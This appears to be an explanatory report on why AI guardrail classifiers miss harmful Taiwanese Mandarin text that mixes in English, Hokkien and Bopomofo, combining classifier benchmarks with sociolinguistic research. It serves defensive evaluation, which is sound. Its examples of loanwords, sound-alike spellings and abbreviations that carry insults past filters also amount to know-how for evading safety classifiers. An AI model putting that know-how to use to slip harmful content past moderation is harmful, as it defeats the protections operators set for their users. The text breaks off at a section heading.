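# Mandarin-English code-switching in Taiwan and the harmful text that safety classifiers miss

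## Guardrail classifiers and mixed-language text

A guardrail classifier is a model that reads messages to and from an AI system and labels each one safe or unsafe before the system passes it on. Chatbot operators use these classifiers to block harmful requests and replies without retraining the chatbot. Most guardrail classifiers learn from single-variety training data, in which each example uses only one standard form of one language. But many people code-switch, meaning they use two or more languages, or forms of a language, in one stretch of speech or writing, often within a single sentence. Some linguists call switching within a sentence code-mixing, but the broader sense of code-switching includes it.

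In Taiwan, a Mandarin sentence may contain English words, phonetic symbols, and words from Hokkien, a Sinitic language also called Taiwanese that many people there speak alongside Mandarin. A classifier may miss harm in such a sentence. Sociolinguistic theories about when people switch languages and what a switch conveys give some idea of which harmful sentences a classifier is likely to miss.

The running example in this section is an invented sentence, 「他們那種人就是 low」 ("people like that are just low"). The Mandarin words 他們 ("they"), 那種人 ("that kind of person") and 就是 ("simply are") are not insults. Neither is "low" in most English text, where it describes things like prices, batteries and temperatures. In Taiwanese Mandarin, however, "low" is a put-down for people or things the speaker considers tasteless or inferior. The sentence is mild, and many moderators would leave it alone. But in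 a thread about an ethnic minority, on a service whose rules forbid demeaning such groups, it counts as harmful. To see why, a reader has to understand "low" in its Taiwanese sense and notice whom the Mandarin words refer to.

A sentence can mix languages, varieties, scripts and registers. Mandarin, Hokkien and English are languages. A variety is the form of a language used in a particular place or group. Taiwanese Mandarin and the Mandarin of mainland China, for example, share most of their grammar but differ in some of their vocabulary. A script is a set of written signs, such as Han characters, the Latin alphabet or Bopomofo, the phonetic symbols that Taiwanese children use to learn to read and many adults use to type. Register is the style of language that suits a setting, such as an official notice or banter on PTT, a large Taiwanese text-based forum.

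The running example mixes two languages and two scripts. A longer invented version also mixes regional varieties and registers: 「敬告各位:他們那種人拍的視頻就是 low ㄏㄏ」, "Notice to all: the videos that people like that make are just low, heh". It begins like a public notice and ends like a forum post. 視頻 ("video") is the usual mainland word, while speakers of Taiwanese Mandarin normally use 影片. The ㄏㄏ at the end is the Bopomofo symbol for an h sound, doubled to represent a laugh.

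### From message to label

A guardrail system intercepts a user's prompt before it reaches the language model, and one or more classifiers check whether it is safe. If they flag it as unsafe, the system may block it or issue a warning. Chu, Wang and Huang describe this process in *TWGuard* (2026), a Chunghwa Telecom Laboratories study of guardrails for Taiwanese text.

According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard*, Meta's Llama Guard 3 receives each message inside a template that also contains a policy, which is a list of 14 hazard categories. It then generates "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories that the message violates.

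Behind the label there is a number. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a classifier that makes the number explicit. Its input has an instruction that sets how strict to be, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text under review. The model computes a raw score for "yes" and another for "no" as the next word, and the safety score follows from the two:

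score = exp(yes) / (exp(yes) + exp(no))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the threshold for a "yes" is 0.5. Suppose the question is whether the sentence with "low" insults a group of people, and the raw scores are 0.2 for "yes" and 1.4 for "no". The safety score is then about 0.23, which is below the threshold, so the classifier labels the sentence safe. A harmful message labeled safe is a miss, or false negative.

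A threshold of 0.2 would have caught it, but would also have flagged every harmless message with a score between 0.2 and 0.5. Developers handle this trade-off in different ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a classifier from Astroware AI, describes a separate threshold for each label, so that the classifier can catch more harm in high-risk categories and flag fewer harmless messages in others. Llama Guard outputs a word instead of a score, but Chu and colleagues derive a score from the probability the model assigned to its first word. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen Team adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context. Strict mode counts controversial messages as unsafe and loose mode counts them as safe.

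A classifier can also understand every word of a sentence and still pass it because its policy doesn't cover that kind of harm. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category of "unethical acts" that includes stereotypes, discrimination and insults, so the sentence with "low" would fall under it. Under a policy that covers only violence and crime, "safe" would be the correct label for the same sentence. Tests therefore have to specify the policy before they can count misses.

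### Counting misses

The usual measures all come from four counts. The ones below are invented, for a test with 1,000 messages of which 100 are harmful.

| | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe messages | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 60 out of 75, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of safe messages that the classifier flags, here 15 out of 900, or 1.7 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60), or 0.69. Many papers report it multiplied by 100, as 69.

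Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 94.5 percent in this example, even though the classifier misses two in five harmful messages. A classifier that labelled everything safe would still reach 90 percent. The same problem occurs in real multilingual tests. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for text and images, compares classifiers on harmful prompts in many languages and finds that several reach high precision by flagging too little non-English text. As a result, their recall drops sharply while their accuracy still looks good.

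Averages can hide mixed text in the same way. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful messages mix Mandarin and English and the classifier catches 2 of them. Recall is then 20 percent on the mixed messages and 64 percent on the other 90, but the published figure is still 60 percent. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, warn that aggregate scores can mask failures in particular languages, so they report results for each language. A breakdown by language still has no row for mixed-language sentences unless someone adds one. Chu and colleagues, who test on Taiwanese text in general, give no separate figure for Mandarin-English sentences.

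### What support for a language covers

A developer's claim that a classifier supports a language may rest on safety examples in that language, or on little more than what the underlying language model learned before anyone trained it to judge harm. The table lists what developers and testers state about some widely used classifiers. The ShieldGemma entry comes from Chu and colleagues, and the one for Llama Guard 4 comes from Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* model card, which refers back to the languages of Llama Guard 3. The list for Nemotron Safety Guard comes from NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* documentation, and the one for PolyGuard from Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*.

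| Classifier | Languages | Entry for Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | Mainly English | None |
| Llama Guard 3 and 4 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | None |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Mandarin, Spanish, Thai | "Mandarin" |
| PolyGuard | Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish, Thai | "Chinese" |
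| Qwen3Guard | "119 languages and dialects"; 13 have a stated share of the training data | "Zh" |
| HaloGuard 1.0 | 46, by translation from English | "Chinese" |

The Qwen Team says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages, but 13 of them account for more than 94 percent of its training data. Chinese makes up 26.6 percent and English 21.9 percent. The team made much of the multilingual data by translating existing examples into 15 other languages. For most of the 119, then, support presumably means that the underlying Qwen3 model can read the language.

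Releases from the summer of 2026 list more languages but do not divide Chinese more finely. The benchmarks in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a paper on guardrails for AI agents, cover 133 languages. Norwegian has three entries, one general and one for each of its two written standards, while "Chinese (zh)" is listed without a region or script. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5, which Singh and colleagues released in August, was trained on 12 languages, and its in-house safety examples were translated from English. The researchers caution that the model may under-detect harm in "less represented dialects, languages, or cultural settings" and advise operators to audit it on their own users.

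Test sets cover fewer languages than the training lists. Calvi and colleagues evaluate Shieldstral on 13 text benchmarks, 11 of which are in English only. HaloGuard's headline average F1 of about 91 comes from seven of those 11, so it is not evidence of how well HaloGuard performs in its 46 other languages.

### Does a missing language matter?

A language model trained on a lot of Japanese text might be able to apply what it learned about harm in English to Japanese. Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *WildGuardTestJP*. They had a model translate WildGuardTest, an English set of 1,725 prompts and replies, into Japanese, then critique and revise its own draft. A second model graded the translations, and the team tried to replace the 71 prompts and 111 replies graded as bad. Seven people labelled 200 of the Japanese samples for harm. Their labels for prompts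 matched the original English labels in 79.5 percent of cases, and they agreed with one another about as well as the annotators of the English set had.

The classifiers with little or no Japanese safety training did clearly worse than the multilingual ones. This could be because they are weaker classifiers overall. The Qwen Team had already run the same models on the English original, and comparing the two sets of results separates the effect of the language from the quality of the model. The figures are F1 scores for harmful prompts.

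| Classifier | English original | Japanese translation |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 88.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 76.4 | 67.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.2 | 46.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88.9 | 87.9 |

Two teams ran these tests, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. The first three classifiers lose 8 to 12 points when the same content is in Japanese, while the two with Japanese in their training data lose at most one point. WildGuard still scores 77, so some knowledge of harm carries over from English. Kavumba and colleagues also trained a classifier on a Japanese translation of WildGuard's training data, and it scored 88.5, level with PolyGuard.

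Chinese shows a similar pattern. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores for detecting harmful replies in PolyGuard's benchmark, which consists of translations. Llama Guard 4 falls from 66.4 in English to 56.0 in Chinese, and ShieldGemma 9B from 51.3 to 46.9, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in strict mode falls only from 79.3 to 77.6. Training in a language evidently helps on translated text in that language. But these tests cover one standard language at a time, and neither contains Taiwanese usage except by accident.

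### Chinese in Taiwan

Chu and colleagues use one word to show why support for Chinese doesn't necessarily cover Taiwan. 媳婦 (xífù) commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan, but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. A reader in Beijing could take the invented sentence 「我愛上了我媳婦」 to mean that a man has fallen in love with his wife, while a reader in Taipei would think he has fallen in love with his son's wife. Every character is standard, so nothing in the text marks the Taiwanese usage as unfamiliar to a classifier that has learned only the mainland sense.

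The right label for a prompt can depend on place as well as meaning. Chu and colleagues point out that prompts about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, although people speak Mandarin in both. They also note that earlier studies mostly evaluate guardrails by language rather than place, so a good score for "Chinese" doesn't show how well a guardrail works in Taiwan. In their own test on Taiwanese text in general, Llama Guard 3 missed more than two in five of the harmful prompts, which suggests that some models have a large gap in coverage there.

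Another obstacle to detecting mixed sentences is that most multilingual training data is translated. In PolyGuard's training set, 1.47 million of 1.91 million examples are machine translations. Code-switching could enter through the remainder, which comes from real conversations with chatbots. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, translation models "default to clean, formal, standard-variety prose" whatever the style of the original. An English sentence that calls a group trashy will probably come back with a Mandarin adjective such as 低級 ("vulgar") rather than the code-switched "low".

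HaloGuard's developers try to counter part of this. They require their translation model to name the register of the source text first and then preserve it, and they give it guidance on loanwords. They also require one script for each language. Hindi must appear in Devanagari, "never Romanized Hinglish", the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians type in Latin letters. This rule keeps the Hindi data consistent but excludes a common way of writing.

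Script alone can also mislead a classifier. For an early version of HaloGuard, the developers translated only the harmful examples. The model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers corrected this by translating harmless examples as well. With these, the model can learn that Chinese text may be harmful or harmless, but the correction provides no examples in which an English word inside a Chinese sentence determines whether the sentence is harmful.

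The Qwen Team's procedure affects mixed text most directly, because its methods for controlling translation quality included "language mixing detection". This check is sensible, since translation models sometimes leave source-language words in their output, but it cannot distinguish those words from English words that a Taiwanese writer would have chosen.

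## How English is used in Taiwanese Mandarin writing

The effect of leaving mixed sentences out of a classifier's training data depends on how common they are in Taiwan and how they use English words. Linguists have studied both in newspapers, conversations and online forums, though not with guardrails in mind.

### How common English is

The largest count comes from *English as Local Linguistic Repertoires in Readers' Comments in Taiwanese Newspapers*, which covers comments in the Liberty Times and the United Daily News from 1995 to 2015. The corpus has 88,952 comments and more than 53 million tokens, the small units of text counted in the study. English accounts for about 1 percent of tokens in the Liberty Times and 0.4 percent in the United Daily News. The average comment has about 600 tokens, closer in length to a letter to the editor than to a forum reply. At those rates, it would contain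 about six English tokens in the Liberty Times and two or three in the United Daily News.

Much of this English is unlikely to make a harmless comment harmful. Ordinary English words were the most common type, but abbreviations of proper nouns were almost as frequent. A few abbreviations, such as APEC, WTO and SARS, made up a significant part of that group. Brand and product names also appeared often. Terms like SARS come and go with the news, which may be one reason the study describes English in the comments as "fragmented, dynamic, and unstable".

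English use rose sharply after 2013. *A Diachronic Study of Code Mixing in Taiwan Newspapers* (Yeh, 2014) found that mixing had already clearly increased in the United Daily News between 1988 and 2012. Over that period, the newspaper also used more languages and represented them in more ways.

Forum counts are smaller and harder to compare. For a master's dissertation, *Language Change through Language Contact in Computer-Mediated Communication in Taiwan*, Tsai (2007) examined 826 articles and their replies on PTT's Gossiping board from March to May 2007 and counted 125 switches into English and 50 into Hokkien. If that includes every occurrence, the rate is about one English switch for every seven articles. Without a total word count, this cannot be converted into a percentage comparable with the newspapers' figures.

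A more recent sample comes from Dcard, a Taiwanese discussion platform whose users are mostly anonymous. For a bachelor's thesis, *Code-switching and linguistic borrowing of English language by Taiwanese users*, Kuusikorpi (2025) collected 600 posts and comments from three popular Dcard forums in March and April 2025, selecting only those that contained English or Latin letters. The sample therefore shows the proportions of different kinds of English but not how often Dcard users write it. It also can't establish Kuusikorpi's conclusion that borrowed items have become much more numerous since the earlier studies, though that may well be true.

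Names of people, brands, websites and the like made up 30.3 percent of the items, and other abbreviations 22.2 percent. English words and phrases made up only 15.2 percent. Another 14.4 percent combined Chinese characters and Latin letters in one term, such as 原 PO ("original poster") or I 人 ("I-person", an introvert). The rest were emoticons, quotations and miscellaneous uses.

If these proportions are typical, most of the Latin letters in Taiwanese posts have little to do with harm. The exceptions can be hard to spot. One Dcard commenter told another, who had been criticising people, 「你這個頂多 PR40 吧」 ("you're PR40 at most"). PR stands for percentile rank, which many Taiwanese know from school entrance exams, so PR40 places a person in the lower half. The insult is mild, and only the abbreviation and the number convey it.

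### Which words come from English

Most of the English consists of single words inside a Mandarin sentence. Chang's (2001) master's thesis, *Code-mixing of English and Taiwanese in Mandarin Discourse*, examined conversations, radio talk shows and bulletin-board posts. In the spoken data, mixing was far more frequent than code-switching in Chang's narrower sense of the term. Speakers mostly inserted content words, and the two main patterns were English noun phrases and Hokkien verb phrases.

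Tsai's later counts from PTT lean the same way. The table groups the rarer categories together.

| Type of switch | English | Hokkien |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 40 (32%) | 10 (20%) |
| Verbs | 22 (17.6%) | 15 (30%) |
| Adjectives | 20 (16%) | 12 (24%) |
| Abbreviations | 17 (13.6%) | 0 |
| Adverbs | 9 (7.2%) | 0 |
| Phrases | 3 (2.4%) | 9 (18%) |
| Other | 14 (11.2%) | 4 (8%) |
| Total | 125 | 50 |

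The contrast on PTT is modest. Verbs outnumber nouns among the Hokkien switches by only 15 to 10, and users took more verbs in total from English than from Hokkien. Still, two studies of different material found the same tendency. Tsai's explanation is that Hokkien verbs and phrases express emotion, humour and solidarity more vividly, and that they fit easily into Mandarin because the two languages have similar sentence structures. English often supplies words for new things and ideas.

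Adjectives probably matter more for harm than their share suggests, since many insults depend on a word that describes a person. Most of the English adjectives in Tsai's data, such as "social", "nice" and "lucky", describe people or their feelings. Most of the Hokkien adjectives, such as 聳 (*song*, "vulgar"), also describe people.

Some English nouns become adjectives in Taiwanese Mandarin. One PTT user wrote 「抽菸才 man 啊」, meaning roughly that smoking is what makes someone manly. Another, complaining about a device with a fixed battery, wrote 「太 JOKE 了吧」 ("that's too much of a joke"). Both English words sit where a Mandarin adjective would, which a reader relying on English grammar would find odd.

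The meanings of English words also shift. Chang studied "meeting" and "paper", which speakers use even though Mandarin has equivalents, and found that such nouns narrow in meaning but still overlap with the Mandarin words. For example, when a Taiwanese student mentions a "paper" in a Mandarin sentence, they normally mean an academic paper, not a newspaper or a sheet of paper.

"Low" has narrowed in a similar way, to express contempt, as in 「他們那種人就是 low」. The training data of a classifier that works well in English probably includes that sense too, in phrases such as "a low trick", but far less often than the harmless senses.

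### Loanword or switch?

If "low" in these sentences has become part of Taiwanese Mandarin, a classifier could learn it from enough Taiwanese text, as it does any other Mandarin word. If writers are switching into English each time they use it, knowledge of English should help the classifier more.

A single English word in a Mandarin sentence can fit the usual definitions of both borrowing and code-switching. Tsai describes borrowing as speakers bringing foreign features into their native language, and code-switching as alternating between languages in one utterance or conversation. Linguists have long disagreed about how to classify single English words like this.

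In practice, Tsai's classification largely follows spelling. The loanwords are written in Chinese characters that imitate English sounds, while the switches are in Latin letters. "Fans", "model" and "joke" therefore appear in both categories, as the loanwords 粉絲, 麻豆 and 就可 and as the switches "fans", "model" and "JOKE". Typing a word in another script presumably doesn't remove it from the Mandarin vocabulary. The figure of 125 English switches is best read as a count of English items in Latin letters, minus some that Tsai put in other categories.

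Grammar and meaning are better tests. Yeh cites 「全場High到最高點」 ("the whole crowd's excitement reached its peak"), from a newspaper report on New Year fireworks, as an example of code-mixing. "High" is the verb here, followed directly by the Mandarin complement 到最高點 ("to the highest point"). English speakers don't use "high" as a verb this way. Its meaning is also limited to excitement. By both tests, "high" behaves like a loanword, although Tsai also lists it among the switched adjectives. Many Taiwanese also write it with a Chinese character, 嗨.

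"Low" passes the same tests and is used like a Mandarin word. People intensify it with Mandarin words, as in 很 low ("really low") and 太 low 了 ("just too low"), and use it to judge taste or character. Nearly everyone writes it in Latin letters, and most people who use it also know the English word.

Some English words also stay in use for years. Eighteen years after the PTT comment about smoking, a Dcard user wrote 「男生能不能 man 一點」 ("can't guys be a bit more manly?"), still using "man" as a Mandarin adjective. Two examples can't show how widespread the usage was in between, but they make it unlikely that each writer was improvising. But Chang, who used "e-mail" and "download" to study new vocabulary, found that new verbs tend to arrive in English and then gradually give way to Chinese equivalents.

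The "-ing" in 戀愛ing ("in love") is a suffix that writers can attach to almost any verb, so no list of loanwords could include every combination. Tsai found it on the Mandarin verbs for laughing wildly, feeling anxious and despising, each time in brackets, as in (唾棄 ing), "despising". Tsai classes these as hybrid creations and suggests that the ending fills a gap, since Mandarin lacks an equivalent of the English "be" plus "-ing". But Mandarin has other ways to show that an action is in progress, such as putting 在 before the verb, so writers who add "-ing" are more likely to want the playful effect.

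"High", "low" and "man" are therefore better suited to a Taiwanese vocabulary list than to an English one. A classifier has to recognise 戀愛ing as a pattern, but it needs only ordinary English to understand a one-off phrase such as "hair salon", which Tsai also found.

### When the script and the language differ

Taiwanese posts can use Latin letters for words that are not English and Chinese characters for words that are not Mandarin. *Language use in asynchronous computer-mediated communication in Taiwan* (Huang, 2009) studied emails and posts from two bulletin boards and treated languages and writing systems separately. Writers combined Mandarin with English, Hokkien or both, and they combined standard written Chinese with the Latin alphabet, Bopomofo or both.

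Many of the examples in the table come from *Perspectives on Marked Language Choices and Uses in Taiwan* (Wei, 2013). Wei's students collected them from Facebook, and Wei chose them because they seemed representative. Wei notes that the collection wasn't systematic, so the examples show the range of spellings but not how common each one is.

| Written form | Meaning | Language behind it | Script | Source |
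|---|---|---|---|---|
| 花黑噴 | "What happened?" | English | Chinese characters | Wei |
| 3Q | "Thank you" | English | Digit and Latin letter | Wei |
| OK ㄇ | "Is that OK?" | English and Mandarin | Latin letters and Bopomofo | Wei |
| ㄅㄎㄑ | "You're welcome" | Mandarin | Bopomofo | Wei |
| 偶似 | "I am" | Mandarin with a Hokkien accent | Chinese characters | Wei |
| 紅豆泥 | "Really?" | Japanese | Chinese characters | Wei |
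| TMD | "Damn it" | Mandarin | Latin letters | Tsai |
| LKK | "Old" | Hokkien | Latin letters | Tsai |
| 俗辣 | "Coward" | Hokkien | Chinese characters | Tsai |

Readers decode most of these forms by saying them aloud. The characters 花黑噴 mean "flower", "black" and "spray", but read aloud (*huā hēi pēn*) they sound like "what happen". Readers pronounce the digit in 3Q in Mandarin, as *sān*, so 3Q sounds like "san-kyu". ㄅㄎㄑ gives only the first sound of each syllable in 不客氣 (*bú kèqì*), the usual reply to thanks.

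Literal meanings can make harmless text look harmful, or the reverse. One of Wei's examples, 非死不可 (*fēi sǐ bù kě*), is a jokey name for Facebook, but as an ordinary phrase it means "have to die", so a classifier that took it literally might flag a harmless remark about the website. It might also miss the insult in 俗辣. In Mandarin the first character suggests something common or vulgar and the second something spicy, and only a reader who recognizes the Hokkien word they sound like will understand that it means "coward".

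The accent spellings reflect well-known differences between standard Mandarin and the Mandarin of some Hokkien speakers. The *sh* in 老師 (*lǎoshī*, "teacher") becomes an *s*, so writers spell the word 老蘇 (*lǎosū*). *F* also becomes *h*, so they write 發瘋 (*fāfēng*, "go crazy") as 花轟 (*huāhōng*).

Su (2003), in *The multilingual and multi-orthographic Taiwan-based Internet*, analysed posts from the bulletin boards of two student organisations in Taipei, interviewed members, and identified four popular uses of writing systems. Three put the sounds of English, Hokkien or Hokkien-accented Mandarin into Chinese characters, and the fourth was writing in Bopomofo. Su argues that a language or script keeps its everyday associations when people play with it online. On that view, spelling out an accent brings to mind the kind of person who is supposed to talk that way.

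Such associations can be unkind. According to Tsai, people used to laugh at the accent, which they heard mainly from older speakers. By 2007, young internet users were imitating it for fun. Wei compares the practice with "mock Spanish", the jokey Spanish used by white speakers in the United States, which the anthropologist Jane Hill argued reinforced stereotypes of Spanish speakers. Wei sees an important difference in that many people who write mock Taiwanese Mandarin are college students quite competent in most of the languages they play with, whereas many users of mock Spanish don't speak Spanish fluently.

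That weakens the comparison, but a student from a Hokkien-speaking family can still ridicule someone older or less educated. If a writer quotes a political opponent in accent spelling, the insult may be entirely in the spelling, and rewriting the quote in standard characters would remove it.

Some odd spellings come from the way people type. A person who types Mandarin in Bopomofo has to choose among characters with the same sound, and many people take the first one listed. This may be how someone comes to write 「她英文很濫」, "her English is terrible", with 濫 ("overflow") in place of 爛 ("rotten"). Leaving the word in Bopomofo avoids this choice. It is also convenient for Hokkien words, since many writers don't know the standard characters for them. These habits were familiar enough by 2006 that, as Tsai reports, Taiwan's college entrance exam asked candidates to rewrite 3Q and similar expressions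 in standard Mandarin.

### What writers use English for

Chang found that switching into English and Hokkien helped speakers report what someone else had said and make assessments. The sentence with "low" is one such assessment. The third function concerns taboo subjects.

*Code-alternation in Online Discussion Forums in Taiwan* (2007), a conference abstract on student bulletin boards at one university, lists similar purposes. Students used English to express emotion or avoid negative connotations, to be precise, to repeat a point and to quote. Quotations can be hard for a classifier to judge because the writer may be endorsing the words, criticising them or mocking the speaker. Taiwanese internet users also imitate other people's mixed speech. National Central University gives the example of a line by the former Kaohsiung mayor Han Kuo-yu, 「白天是student、晚上是security guard」 ("a student by day,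 a security guard by night"), which many people discussed and copied.

Humour is the purpose that best fits Wei's Facebook examples. Much of the joke in 花黑噴 is that the characters mean one thing but sound like another. *The interaction between Mandarin Chinese and English*, a study of bulletin boards, chatrooms and instant messages, likewise describes the mixed forms as playful, friendly, trendy and easier to type.

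Tsai gives more weight to convenience than to style. "Homestay" has eight letters, while its Chinese equivalent, 寄宿家庭, takes eleven in a phonetic spelling such as pinyin. Kuusikorpi objects that switching between scripts on a keyboard takes extra steps, which could cancel the advantage for writers who aren't used to it. None of these studies measured keystrokes, which Tsai leaves to future work. Convenience also can't explain the use of "low", since a Mandarin adjective such as 爛 is easy to type.

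Some switches have no obvious purpose. Dcard users wrote "or" and "anyhow" in otherwise Chinese sentences, although Mandarin has common words for both. Kuusikorpi takes this as a sign that people sometimes switch for no specific reason, which would be hard to reconcile with theories that explain switching by the speaker's goals, such as Myers-Scotton's markedness model. Kuusikorpi also accepts that the motive may be unconscious.

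Habit probably matters too. Kuusikorpi describes an earlier study by Chen of students at National Sun Yat-sen University. Students who regularly encountered English in their courses switched more often, and inserted longer pieces of English, than those whose teachers mainly used Mandarin. An English word that is a conspicuous choice for one writer may therefore be ordinary for another.

### Swearing and delicate subjects

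In the Chinese abstract of Chang's thesis, the third function of switching is 委宛語 ("euphemism"), while in the English abstract it is "taboo expressions". A euphemism avoids a forbidden word and a taboo expression uses one, but both terms can describe what a speaker does when switching languages to mention something taboo less bluntly.

Chang's results suggest that speakers used Hokkien verbs for vividness, and English verbs as euphemisms or for new concepts. *The interaction between Mandarin Chinese and English* also lists euphemisms among the things English supplies online. Wei mentions taboo as a purpose of unusual language choices but gives no example.

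Swearing draws more on Mandarin and Hokkien than on English. Tsai notes that PTT users swore in both languages, and the dissertation's section on swearwords has no English ones. English does supply milder exclamations, such as OMG and its Chinese-character version, 喔買尬. Tsai explains that a PTT user would choose the Hokkien word 俗辣 for "coward" because the Mandarin equivalent, 懦夫, sounds too formal for the setting.

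Research elsewhere has found the same split. In an experiment that the psychologists Bond and Lai reported in 1986, Chinese students in Hong Kong spoke longer about embarrassing topics in English, their second language, than in Cantonese. The linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele surveyed multilingual people and found that they generally felt swearwords were strongest in their first language. In 2016 Rudra and colleagues analysed 430,000 tweets by Indian users and found that Hindi-English bilinguals preferred Hindi for negative opinions and swearing.

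The way people learn each language can explain all these results. They learn the strong words of their first language in childhood, along with scoldings and quarrels, but often learn a second language in a classroom. First-language words therefore tend to feel more intense and second-language words more distant. This leads people to swear in their first language, because they want intensity when they are angry, and to use their second for embarrassing subjects, because they want distance.

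This explanation is plausible for Taiwan but incomplete. Like many Taiwanese, the Hong Kong students have a Chinese language as their first language and English as a second, but they spoke whole stretches of English. Taiwanese forum users mostly insert a single English word, which may not create the same distance. In Taiwan, the language of strong feeling could also be either Hokkien or Mandarin. A Hokkien insult has the force of a first language for someone who grew up speaking Hokkien at home. Many younger people grew up mainly with Mandarin, and Hokkien may be vivid to them because it sounds informal and local.

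People who write "gay" or "lesbian" in a Chinese sentence may not be seeking emotional distance. Tsai says people write "gay" because 同性戀 takes more effort to type. Kuusikorpi suggests that a Dcard user who wrote 「我是 lesbian」 ("I am a lesbian") may have found the Chinese term too long and formal. Someone who was embarrassed by the Chinese term could write the same sentence, so the wording alone doesn't show the writer's motive.

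If the split holds in Taiwan, the most openly abusive words should usually be Mandarin or Hokkien, and English should appear more often in indirect or seemingly milder remarks. "Low" would fit that pattern if readers find it gentler than 低級 ("vulgar"), but it may no longer feel gentler now that it is an everyday word. These studies did not count insults by language, so the prediction remains untested for Taiwanese text.

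Latin letters can soften a word even when no English is involved. TMD abbreviates a Mandarin curse. A Dcard user who disliked political correctness called it 「有夠 XX」 ("so XX"), with XX replacing a word that was presumably rude.

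## Myers-Scotton's markedness model

The same English word can pass unnoticed in one Mandarin conversation and sound like a provocation in another. The American linguist Carol Myers-Scotton developed the markedness model to explain such differences, working mainly from conversations in Kenya and other African countries. She set out its core in a 1983 article, *The Negotiation of Identities in Conversation*, and a fuller version in a 1993 book, *Social Motivations for Codeswitching*. In *Calculating Speakers* (2001), she and Agnes Bolonyai recast it as a theory of rational choice.

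### Rights, obligations and expected languages

The model starts with what people expect of each other. A bank clerk may ask a customer for a passbook and refuse a withdrawal that breaks the rules. The customer can expect correct service, but not a favour. If the two turn out to be cousins, their expectations change. Myers-Scotton calls these mutual expectations a rights-and-obligations set. The set that applies depends on who is talking, where, and about what.

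People learn from experience which language usually goes with which set of rights and obligations. That language is the unmarked choice for the exchange, and any other is a marked choice. Myers-Scotton's chapter *A Theoretical Introduction to the Markedness Model* (1999) describes this knowledge as shared by members of a community and argues that they can exploit it to change the balance of power in a situation.

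Myers-Scotton modelled her negotiation principle on the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people in a conversation cooperate. Under this principle, speakers choose the form of words that signals the rights and obligations they want to hold between themselves and the addressee for the time being. The addressee does not have to accept them. For example, a customer who addresses a clerk as a relative is asking to be treated like one, and the clerk can refuse.

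Markedness is a matter of degree. A choice can be slightly unusual or completely out of place, and the further it departs from what people expect, the more they look for a reason.

### Four kinds of switching

Sometimes people switch because the situation has changed and a different language is now expected. In one of Myers-Scotton's examples, a security guard at a Nairobi office building questions a visitor in Swahili, the unmarked choice between strangers in the city. The visitor mentions that the employee they have come to see is a Luyia, from western Kenya. The guard, who is also Luyia, switches to the Luyia language. Luyia is unmarked between people from that ethnic group, so both of the guard's choices are unmarked.

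In some groups, mixing languages is the expected choice. Auer, in *The Social Meaning of Bilingual Talk*, gives the example of second- and third-generation Turkish-German bilinguals. Many of them normally mix the two languages, and speaking only Turkish would be marked for them. A single switch in such talk needs no special explanation, because the speaker isn't trying to change the relationship every few words. The habit of mixing as a whole carries the social meaning. Fluency in two languages does not create this habit by itself. Almost all Luxembourgers speak Lëtzebuergesch and are fluent in French, but they rarely alternate between the two in one conversation.

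The model takes its name from the marked choice. A customer at a Nairobi bank asks in Swahili to withdraw money, and the clerk refuses because the last withdrawal was less than seven days ago. The customer then says in Luo, the ethnic language they share, "Help, I'm in trouble." The clerk answers in Luo, agrees to help, and warns the customer not to do it again. The switch replaces the expectations between clerk and customer with those between two Luo speakers, and the clerk accepts the change. Marked choices can also create distance, express anger or claim authority.

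When speakers are unsure which language to expect, they may try one and then another, which Myers-Scotton calls exploratory switching. In her example, a young man at a Nairobi hotel asks a young woman to dance, in Swahili. She refuses several times in Swahili, then switches to English and tells him to stop bugging her. He apologises in English, and she agrees to dance. Myers-Scotton thinks Swahili and English were both possible at a first meeting, and that the pair settled on English by trying both. But the woman's switch could equally be a marked expression of annoyance. To choose between these readings, an analyst has to know which language each of them expected at the start.

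### Markedness and rarity

A choice can be rare in a language as a whole and still be unmarked where it occurs. Taiwanese obituary notices contain classical formulas that most people rarely write anywhere else, and a family that replaced them with conversational Mandarin would surprise readers.

Within one type of exchange, though, frequency is a good guide to what people expect. Myers-Scotton (2002), in *Frequency and intentionality in (un)marked choices in codeswitching*, uses frequency to identify the unmarked choice in the conversations of a Malawian family living temporarily in the United States. She also argues that people in the same conversation may have different unmarked choices. A researcher therefore has to count choices separately for each type of exchange, and perhaps for each speaker.

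We can't tell whether English is marked on a forum from its low share in Taiwanese newspaper comments, which is about 1 percent of tokens at most. The word "low" in 「他們那種人就是 low」 ("people like that are just low") is probably unmarked in forum banter, where it is an everyday put-down. In a school's letter to parents, the same word would be marked, and parents would wonder what the school meant by it.

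### Gumperz's two types

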